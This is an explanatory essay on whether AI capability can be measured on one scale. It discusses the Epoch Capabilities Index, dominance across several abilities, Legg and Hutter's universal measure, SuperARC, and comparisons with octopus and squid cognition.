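The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A plain average would be misleading because few models are tested on every benchmark, and a model tested only on easy ones would look better than it is. Early benchmarks also become useless for comparing new models once those models all score near the maximum.

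Epoch AI avoids both problems by estimating the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. The expected score is 27% for a model with a capability of 130, 50% for one at 140 and 73% for one at 150. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the expected scores closest to the observed ones. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

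The data do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so Epoch fixes two points by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that this makes the index something like IQ. A 15-point gain at one place on the scale need not be the same increase in ability as one elsewhere, because the model's assumptions determine the size of the steps. Extending the index's trend line into the future is therefore risky, for the same reason as with the Mohs scale.

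The ECI also assumes that one dimension is enough, so the evidence for a general ability is how well that assumption fits, not the existence of an ECI score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate analysis, found one large component and a second barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, which require many steps of independent work, but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch named the second component after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have different strengths, and the index doesn't show which is better at a particular job. Epoch AI describes the work behind the index as an early attempt to combine benchmarks.

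Some researchers would keep a single score but stop treating it as a measure of hidden intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They propose measuring generality, meaning a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, together with how its success declines as tasks get harder. The decline matters because two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. This approach avoids the question of what lies behind the scores, but the critics' original complaint still applies because expected performance depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts.

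### Scoring AI on human abilities

Another approach is to score AI on each of the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). According to Krakauer, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy. Google DeepMind has its own list of ten cognitive faculties. Scoring each ability separately can reveal a weakness that a single index would hide.

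Kearns warns against applying human categories of ability wholesale to AI. A test that measures mathematical reasoning in people may not do so in a language model, because the questions might have been in its training data. He prefers to derive the categories from the models' own scores. But categories found this way depend on existing benchmarks, so they will omit any ability that nobody has tested.

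Experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues show how the same test can make different demands on people and machines. In one test of working memory, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid returning to boxes that can no longer contain one. People have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models received a full record of their earlier moves because they have no memory between turns. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it, so remembering was most of the difficulty for them. Several models scored near zero on the harder image version even though they had the record.

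Adding a text description to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. On the text versions of all three tests in the study, including Raven's matrices and a card-sorting game with changing rules, the best models matched or beat the human participants. The human samples had only 9 to 11 people. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest systems. Even so, a model's score on a "working memory" test need not reflect the ability that the test measures in people.

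The researchers also checked whether people and models found the same versions of the tests difficult. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order of difficulty agreed with the human order about as well as people agreed with one another, but for the other eight models, the agreement was close to zero or negative. So there can be a strong general factor among models even when their strengths and weaknesses are quite unlike ours.

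### How one factor can produce a jagged profile

A simple example shows why this is not a contradiction. Suppose three models and an average person take two tests, each scored out of 100:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Average person | 50 | 95 |

The two tests are perfectly correlated among the models. Every 20 extra points on test A come with 10 extra on test B, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet the best model has a jagged profile, scoring 30 points above the average person on test A and 65 points below on test B.

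Factor analysis doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how high the scores are overall. If every model gained 70 points on test B, their scores would be 80, 90 and 100. The correlation, the factor and the percentage of variation it explains would all stay the same, but the best model would now beat the average person on both tests.

The single factor also does not guarantee that models will catch up with people on test B as they improve. In the original example, a model that continued along the same line would score only 40 on test B when it reached the maximum of 100 on test A. For models to match people, developers would have to find an improvement that raised test B scores by more than past improvements did. They might find one, but the correlation between the tests is not a reason to expect it.

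Adding the average person to the analysis makes the single factor disappear. The correlation between the tests drops from 1 for the models alone to about −0.08 for all four test-takers. The person scores between Models 1 and 2 on test A but far above all the models on test B, so they have no sensible place on the line that ranks the models perfectly.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, to the data behind an index like Epoch's. Average people score almost perfectly on some visual puzzles but close to chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index could not rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the researchers gave each test-taker four abilities. A strong ability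 can compensate for a weak one, and each benchmark gives the abilities different weights. This version predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability.

The best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. For example, domain experts scored 43% on a set of chemistry questions, and the best model scored 81%. The researchers caution that such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic tasks, the best models had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026. In fluid intelligence, they were probably better than the average person but worse than experts. The fourth ability was performance on older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the newest models, so the comparison with people on this ability means little.

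These placements are uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, they had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still ranked below the average person in fluid intelligence. The analysis also predates GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly scored high on ARC-AGI-2, one of the puzzle benchmarks that define the fluid-intelligence scale. The gap between the best models and experts may therefore have narrowed already.

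## If intelligence has many dimensions, can anything be smarter than humans?

A mind that was better than ours in every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than us, however many dimensions there were. So "smarter than humans" does not lose its meaning just because intelligence has many dimensions, as Kevin Kelly argues it does. It is harder to judge a mind that is better than ours in some dimensions and worse in others, because the answer depends on how much each ability counts, and people disagree about that.

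### Dominance

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

| | Reasoning | Memory | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| AI system | 95 | 90 | 40 |

Ana dominates Ben because she beats him at all three abilities. We can see this without deciding whether reasoning matters more than memory. The size of the units doesn't matter either, because dominance uses only the order of the scores within each column. Unequal steps, like those on the Mohs scale, are therefore not a problem.

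Neither Ana nor the AI system dominates the other. If all three abilities count equally, the system averages 75 and Ana 70. If social understanding counts for half and the others for a quarter each, Ana scores 72.5 and the system about 66. Any two minds with different strengths can be ranked either way, because each comes out ahead when nearly all the weight goes to the ability where it most exceeds the other.

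Dominance is therefore a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Kelly's examples of the octopus, the parrot and the gorilla suggest that some pairs have no ranking, but he concludes that no pair has one. His own premises allow some pairs to be ranked. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of the essay on his website, The Technium, he describes each type of cognition as a continuum and accepts that squirrels exceed us in one of them. Dominance requires only comparisons of this kind, made one dimension at a time. He also lists minds that might one day exist, starting with one like a human mind but faster. If the added speed came with no loss in any other dimension, that mind would dominate ours.

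### The baseball and "largeness" replies

The reply to Kelly from Princeton CITP makes the same point with baseball. A center fielder must run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than the reply's author at all of these, and so is clearly a better center fielder, even though the job requires many skills.

One reader objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder much better than we know those of intelligence. The objection is fair because a claim of dominance always depends on a list of abilities, and adding one can make a clear ranking unclear. The professional might no longer dominate the author, for instance, if the list included writing about AI. A critic can defeat almost any claim of dominance this way, but by the same reasoning people would not be smarter than squirrels, which are better at remembering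 where acorns are.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* responds by comparing intelligence to size, borrowing from an April Fools' Day parody. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) pretend to prove in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* that no machine can be larger than a human. They ask whether "human-level largeness" means the same height, volume or weight, or perhaps the same logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts seem to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". But they conclude that any machine must be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, because there are endless measures.

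A cargo ship is obviously larger than a person, so an argument of this form must be invalid. But the ship is an easy case because it exceeds a person in height, volume and weight. If a python is longer than a man but weighs less, which one is larger depends on whether we measure length or weight. The parody shows that a loosely defined word can still be useful when the measures agree, but not that they agree when we compare a person with an AI system.

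AGI Friday accepts that AI is far better than people in some ways and far worse in others, such as being a useful employee. It defines AGI as the point at which nobody can identify ways in which AI is less capable than people. That point may be hard to date, just as nobody can name the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but the change still happens.

By that definition, AI would have to match or beat people at every ability that anyone thinks to check. AGI Friday admits that adult humans do not pass this test against chimpanzees, which may be smarter in very specific ways. A commenter on Expertium's post gives the example of choosing a safe path through the treetops. AGI Friday argues that such exceptions stop mattering, because people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, while chimpanzees survive only because people let them. This argument drops the requirement of dominance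 and gives nearly all the weight to the power to reshape the world, which makes sense for someone worried about human extinction but would not suit every purpose.

### How often one mind dominates another

Suppose minds differ in ten abilities, and skill at one doesn't predict skill at the others. If we pick two minds at random, the first has a one-in-two chance of being ahead on any given ability. Its chance of being ahead on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, the same as the chance of getting ten heads in a row. The chance that either mind is ahead on all ten is twice that, 1/512. Kelly would be nearly right about such minds, because almost every comparison would depend on how the abilities are weighted.

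Human abilities are not like this, because scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Suppose instead that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 and that scores follow a bell curve. Each ability can then be the sum of two equally variable parts, a general part that all ten share and a specific part of its own. The chance of dominance follows in three steps:

1. Let G be the first mind's lead over the second in the general part, and let S₁ to S₁₀ be its leads in the specific parts. Any of these can be negative.
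2. The first mind dominates if G + Sᵢ is above zero for all ten abilities. This is the same as saying that −G is smaller than every one of the ten S values.
3. −G and the ten S values are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that −G is the smallest is therefore 1/11.

The chance that either mind dominates the other is 2/11, or 18%, about 93 times as high as with independent abilities. Changing the balance between the general and specific parts gives the other rows of this table:

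| Correlation between every pair of abilities | Chance that one of two random minds dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 1 | 100% |

The stronger the general factor, the more often one mind is clearly smarter than another, and the less the answer depends on how many abilities are compared. If abilities are independent, each extra one halves the chance that the first mind beats the second on all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between abilities, the chance is 1/(n + 1) for n abilities, so it takes about twice as many abilities to halve it. For higher correlations, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves bounds under which the chance falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − 1/ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At 0.8, it takes about sixteen times as many abilities to halve the chance.

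Average correlations between benchmarks across AI models are often around 0.7 or 0.8, so if two models are picked at random, one should quite often outscore the other on every one of ten tests. But this calculation assumes that both minds come from the same population, so it cannot be used to compare a person with an AI system.

The calculation also assumes that each mind is equally likely to be ahead on any given ability. If one mind instead has a 99% chance of being ahead on each of ten independent abilities, its chance of dominating is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The professional center fielder has this kind of advantage over the amateur, and would probably dominate even if baseball skills were uncorrelated. With 100 independent abilities, the same 99% chance on each gives only a 37% chance of dominating.

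### Rankings that need weights

When each of two minds is better at something, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts. Wages could supply the weights, because employers already pay more for some abilities than for others. They suit the practical question of how much paid work a system could do. But wages reflect scarcity as well as difficulty. Cheap calculators made fast arithmetic almost worthless as a job skill, although people who were good at it remained just as good. An AI system that does something cheaply can therefore reduce the weight of the ability it excels at. Wages also ignore unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and two minds could swap ranks just because wages had changed.

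AI researchers more often appeal to breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Google DeepMind's description of AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Whether a system can do "most" tasks depends on how one divides them up. Translation among 100 languages could count as one task, or as 9,900 if each language pair counts separately in each direction. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is more demanding, since it requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, so the weights matter less, but someone still has to decide which domains are of interest.

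A ranking can be convincing without exact weights. In the table of invented scores, the AI system does not dominate Ben, but it beats him under any weights that give social understanding no more than half the total. Someone who is sure of that limit can rank the AI system above Ben without narrowing the weights further. The same limit does not settle the comparison with Ana, because some weights within it favor her and others favor the AI system. Unlike dominance, this method requires the units of the three scales to be comparable.

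### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most ambitious attempt to avoid human judgement about weights comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as a trainer uses food to teach an animal that cannot understand speech. The agent's score is:

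Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's reward in each environment by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)), and sums over every environment that a program can describe. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

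Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. People who answer 10 choose the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that do the same.

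The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it earns high rewards in only one environment, which is fairly complex. A simple program that records which actions have led to high rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, would score higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent built to do well across all environments could do worse on Earth than one that starts with knowledge of Earth, and that nobody would want the first agent to drive their car. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial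 Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. They argue that the choice of machine makes little difference, because translating programs between machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. But ten extra bits cut a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

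Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can distort the score. An environment could give an agent full reward for ever if it first presses the left button and nothing for ever if it first presses the right button, whatever it does afterwards. A valid choice of weights can put 99.9% of the total on this environment and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments as before. Any agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. Leike and Hutter could use a similar method to bring any agent that a computer can run close to the maximum score, even one that does nothing. They could also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on its own reference machine, close to zero. They concluded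 that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These are extreme cases, and Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural. Two reasonable machines might rank most agents similarly. But no one had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a natural machine to resemble some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

Leike and Hutter also proved that dominance can't rank agents if the list of environments has no limit. For any two agents that behave differently, a program can describe an environment that always rewards one and gives the other nothing after their first relevant difference. A second environment can do the opposite, so neither agent dominates. This is the best mathematical support for Kelly's view, but it requires counting environments that exist only to punish a particular choice, and people have a more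 limited set of tasks in mind when they call someone smarter.

### SuperARC

A recent test called SuperARC is also meant to avoid using humans as the standard. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the work, objects in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that most tests require AI to behave like an intelligent person. He defines superintelligence as the ability to flawlessly abstract the key features of data and predict whatever is predictable. His team uses a theory of randomness to identify what no system could predict, so that an ideal system would not be penalized for failing to predict it.

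The tasks include continuing short sequences and inferring the process that produced a set of data. Zenil treats this as a form of compression. Astronomers, for example, replaced long records of where the planets had been with a few laws that predict where they will be. In his view, a good explanation is a short program that reproduces the data, an idea closely related to Legg and Hutter's K.

The team made the problems gradually more complex and found that language models soon did badly. Newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers tune models to human-centred tests at the expense of a deeper kind of intelligence. SuperARC may instead measure a fairly narrow skill that developers have had little reason to improve. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence on whether SuperARC scores predict success at other work, such as scientific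 research.

SuperARC still depends on human judgement about which abilities count. Zenil chose abstraction and prediction because they are useful in science, and deliberately left out social intelligence, which he thinks people may be better at than logic. Choosing different abilities could produce a different ranking without being any more biased towards humans.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence"

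The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can combine all the goals and environments into a single score without arbitrary choices. One model of intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different score.

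They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A familiar intelligence thinks like we do and tends to find the same things easy. A strange one can be far better than people at one task and then make a mistake that almost no person would make. Such a system may never go through a stage where it is broadly like a human.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a few bizarre errors do not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, found that classifiers respond consistently to real image features that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody takes them as proof that people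 lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to high scores. An AI system that does well on an IQ test has shown that it can solve that kind of puzzle, but they don't think this justifies assuming that it has other abilities. They are right to warn against crediting the system with the abilities of a person who got the same score. The warning goes too far if it means that one score is no evidence of other abilities, because benchmark scores are correlated across models. They also rely partly on Howard Gardner's disputed theory of separate intelligences.

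Their account agrees with the replies to Kelly more than it first appears to. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", which is a ranking without exact weights, like the one between the AI system and Ben. They also treat superintelligence as a meaningful idea, since they allow that a system with no significant weaknesses would qualify. But they think a system with broad abilities and some weaknesses is much more likely, because AI and human minds work so differently that people will probably stay ahead at something. The reply from Princeton CITP predicts that machines will surpass us gradually, in one dimension after another. The two sides disagree about what future systems will be able to do, and counting the dimensions of intelligence cannot settle that.

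### How a jagged profile can come to dominate

A system can dominate people and still have a jagged profile. A commenter on Expertium's post asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better than human experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another. In the table of invented scores, the AI system trails Ana only in social understanding, by 40 points. If that gap shrinks by 10 points a year and the system keeps its other leads, it will dominate her after four years, though it will still be much further ahead in some abilities than in others. If the gap shrinks by 2 points a year, this will take twenty years. The system's average score doesn't help predict the date, since it is already higher than Ana's.

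Kelly predicts that no single AI will do everything better than we do, because he thinks specialists always beat do-it-all designs. Even if they do, a general system could lose to a specialised machine at every task and still beat people at all of them. Kelly notes that machines as a class already beat people at physical feats such as running and lifting, but that no single machine does everything better. Software is easier to combine than physical machines. A program that chose the right specialist for each problem would be nearly as good as the best available specialist at every task. Another of Expertium's commenters gave the example of ChatGPT, which could not reliably work out what a JavaScript program would do until somebody connected it to software that runs JavaScript.

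A comment under AGI Friday's essay predicts that even very capable AI systems will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and really do harm their interests. It adds that they may learn to avoid situations they handle badly, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. An AI system could then outperform people at most of what it attempts without ever surpassing them in every ability.

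## What does the comparison with a smart squid show?

Some critics of "superhuman" AI compare it to a smart squid. A very capable squid would be good at what squid do, such as catching prey and avoiding predators, but this would not make it a better human. They argue that AI can likewise become far more capable without moving further up a human scale. The comparison supports the idea that minds can differ in kind, and that a test made for one kind can give misleading results for another. But it doesn't rule out that a mind unlike ours could beat us at our own tasks.

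Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, makes a similar point in Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024). He thinks living things as different as people, insects and bacteria each have their own kind of intelligence, "along different axes". Squid are an especially good example because they and other cephalopods, such as octopuses and cuttlefish, evolved large brains separately from us. Biologists can therefore check how different two kinds of complex mind turned out to be.

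### How cephalopods differ from us

Our last common ancestor with cephalopods lived roughly 600 million years ago. According to Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans’*, it was probably a worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system and patches of light-sensing cells. Hoffmann (2022) notes in *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism* that this is about twice as far back as our last common ancestor with birds.

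An octopus has about 500 million neurons. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts about three-fifths of them in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. The arms can taste, touch and move without instructions from the brain, but the brain can also direct them. Hoffmann describes a transparent maze in which octopuses had to reach out of the water to get food. The chemical sensors in their arms were useless there, so they had to guide the arm by eye, and most of them succeeded.

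Octopus and mammal brains are surprisingly similar in some ways. Both have a map of visual space and neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Octopus brains also strengthen connections between neurons much as mammal brains are thought to do when forming memories, though the molecules involved are different. Two minds can therefore differ greatly in anatomy and chemistry and still do some of the same things. Calling AI a different kind of mind leaves unclear whether it differs in how it works, in what it can do, or in both.

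Most of this evidence concerns octopuses, which researchers have studied more than squid, and the squid's reputation for being smart owes much to them. Rhode Island PBS's *Diving into the Consciousness of Cephalopods and Its Implications for Animal Welfare* reports that almost everything known about cephalopod cognition comes from just a few species. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal from squid about how neurons fire, because some squid nerve fibres are wide enough to hold an electrode, but this work reveals little about how squid think. There are a few striking observations of squid behaviour. For example, *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that pygmy squid hunt with ink, either attacking through the cloud or releasing it to one side and striking from another direction.

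### Octopuses and mirrors

*Octopus bimaculoides can learn to utilize a mirror to localize a reward* (Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether octopuses can use a mirror to find something they cannot see directly. Several mammals and birds can do this, but nobody had shown it in an invertebrate.

The researchers had first considered the classic self-recognition test, in which an experimenter marks an animal's face and watches whether it touches the mark after seeing its reflection. Kieseler told Popular Science that this test suits octopuses badly because their skin is full of sensory cells, so an octopus might feel the mark and touch it without relying on the reflection.

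The experiment had two main stages:

1. **Training.** The researchers hid a live crab in a jar so that the octopus could see it only in a mirror. At first, every octopus went to the reflection. Each needed 10 to 12 trials to learn to go straight to the jar.
2. **Testing.** The octopus started in a box that was open at the top and at the front, facing a mirror as wide as the tank. A projector showed a moving crab on the wall behind the box, to the left or the right. The octopus could see this image only in the mirror, and it earned a real crab by turning round and going to the correct side.

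A projected crab has no smell and doesn't disturb the water, so the octopuses had to rely on sight. The experimenters also left the room during each trial so that their presence could not influence the animals.

Three octopuses completed the study and chose correctly in 22 of 30 trials. Including trials in which an octopus touched the mirror, the total is 29 of 41. In 13 of the 22 correct trials, the octopus climbed over the side of the box, moving away from the reflection towards a place it could not yet see. This makes it unlikely that the octopuses headed for the mirror and noticed the projected crab on the way.

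The evidence is suggestive but limited. In the researchers' simulations, three animals that were guessing did this well less than 1% of the time, but another of their tests gave a probability of nearly 5%. Much of the result comes from one octopus, which was right in 10 of 13 trials, a score that guessing would reach about once in 22 attempts. The other two were right in 6 of 9 and 6 of 8 trials, which guessing would match about once in four and once in seven attempts. The people who scored the trials also knew the experimental conditions.

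It is also unclear what the octopuses learned. They may have worked out where the crab was in the tank, or learned only that a crab in one part of the mirror means food in a particular place. The researchers favour the first explanation, partly because all three octopuses succeeded on their first test trial even though the layout had changed since training. But if all three had been guessing, they would still all have been right on that trial one time in eight, and the researchers accept that their experiment cannot settle the question.

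Kieseler and colleagues suggest that octopuses and mammals separately evolved similar ways of navigating. If the result holds up, it supports the squid comparison less than it might seem to, because it would show that an animal with a brain very unlike ours can still acquire an ability we have.

### Large brains without much social life

A popular explanation for primates' large brains is that each animal in a group has to keep track of allies and rivals. Most cephalopods live alone and die soon after breeding. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, used them to test another explanation. In their mathematical model, a bigger brain uses more energy but lets an animal store more useful knowledge. A solitary species can therefore evolve a large brain if learning to exploit a complex habitat brings in enough extra food.

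The researchers registered their predictions in advance and compared 79 species. Species that lived in shallow water or on the seafloor tended to have larger brains, but measures of social life showed no relationship with brain size. Michael Muthukrishna, who led the research, concludes in LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) that there is "more than one path to evolving intelligence".

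The researchers point out that their study does not show that complex habitats caused the larger brains. Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. The finding fits octopuses better than squid. Many squid live in open water, and Cockerill (2026) notes in *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence* that the few cephalopods known to gather in large groups are mainly squid.

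A different history can produce a different mixture of abilities, but the mixture is hard to guess from the history. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes an experiment in which handlers in identical clothes visited octopuses over several days. Some always brought food and others always poked the animals with a brush. The octopuses came to approach the first group and to avoid or threaten the second, so they could tell individual people apart even though they are mostly solitary. Similarly, knowing how developers build an AI system is not enough to predict what it will be bad at.

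### Unlike minds and human tasks

The squid comparison is convincing because we imagine a squid that improves only at squid skills. A squid that became better at learning in general might also improve at other things, including tasks people care about. The comparison does not show which kind of improvement AI is making.

The phrase "a better human" also has two meanings. It can mean a mind that is more like an ideal human mind, or one that is better at the things humans do. An AI system that won more court cases than any lawyer would still defeat its opponents, even though it would not be a better human in the first sense.

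Chess shows that a mind very different from ours can beat us at a game we invented. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how little more than 20 years passed between the hope that brute-force calculation might work and computers so strong that people could neither compete with them nor help them. Chess programs reached that level by examining far more positions than any person could, and did not have to become more like human players.

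Machines' success at chess shows that a mind doesn't have to resemble ours to surpass us at something we invented. But chess is a single task, so this doesn't show that a machine could beat us at everything, which is a much higher standard.

### How language models differ from squid

Squid evolved to survive in the sea, where nothing selected for skills such as writing essays or passing exams. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them further on tasks that people want done. One commenter on Expertium's post wrote, "AI only plays Pokemon because we tell it to." The commenter expects AI to lose interest in human skills if it is free to develop on its own, but developers currently have strong reasons to push it towards those skills.

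Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that chatbots contain, in some sense, all human knowledge, and that several studies have found human-like biases in them. They attribute chatbots' current limitations to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. They also doubt that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals. In their view, our greatest achievements depend on language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, and many animals have all of these except complex language. This is a generous reading of the animal evidence, but it raises a problem for the squid comparison, because the one thing they say these animals lack is what chatbots are best at.

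Unlike squid, language models also work within human institutions. Students already use chatbots to write coursework, and Pothos and Widdows note that chatbots can mark it with some competence. An AI system can therefore compete with people for the same work, however strange its intelligence, because an employer may care more about the finished work than about the kind of mind that produced it.

Learning from people does not guarantee human-like abilities, though. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* how a system can beat people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. She also observes that a model may answer a question perfectly and then do poorly when the same question is reworded. The squid comparison remains useful as a reminder that people and language models can learn different things from the same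 text.

Human training data also makes a high score harder to interpret. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests in Axios that an AI smarter than an individual person would have to be better at dealing with completely new problems. He adds that an AI should get no credit for a problem if it has data from people solving roughly the same one. Unlike a squid's hunting skills, a model's exam answers may come partly from people.

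An octopus also often appears in debates about AI, but it illustrates a different argument. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. Then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

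Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Unlike the smart squid, their octopus has access to human language and can pass for a person, at least for a while. Someone could agree that text alone cannot teach meaning and still think AI will beat people at most tasks, or believe that chatbots understand language and still consider them a different kind of mind. The example has aged, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and many of them learn from images as well as text, but giving sensible advice does not settle whether they understand it.

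### How human tests can underrate AI

Hoffmann reports that octopuses learn rather slowly in laboratory tests. Yet some captive octopuses took only a few minutes to discover that they could put out bright lights by squirting water at them. He suggests the experiments may not give octopuses a reason to try. A low score can therefore mean that the test doesn't suit the animal.

Tests can underrate AI for similar reasons. For example, GPT-5 scored much lower on a memory puzzle when researchers gave it only images than when they added a text description of the same information. AI abilities also need not develop in the same order as ours, so failing at a task that people find easy is less damning than it looks. *Intelligence is jagged* describes how people often dismiss AI for such failures, though an octopus could equally dismiss people for being unable to taste with their arms.

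A more ambitious argument concerns next-token prediction, the task on which developers first train language models. A token is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂(p). The penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 3 for a probability of 1/8. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

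According to this argument, GPT-2, released in 2019, was already superhuman at this task. People don't notice because they care about only a few tokens. In the sentence "She flew to Ottawa, the capital of Canada", the last word tests knowledge of a fact, so it makes a good exam question. Nobody would write an exam question about how likely "flew" is to follow "She", but both predictions count towards the model's score. A benchmark of questions people find interesting doesn't measure most of what the model has learned to do.

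Next-token prediction is a good example of an ability that human-centred tests leave out, but GPT-2's skill at it doesn't show that the model was more intelligent than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, which can also be accurate because his comparison concerns different tasks. People also have little practice at assigning probabilities to thousands of possible tokens, so testing them against GPT-2 this way is as unfair to them as some laboratory tests are to octopuses.

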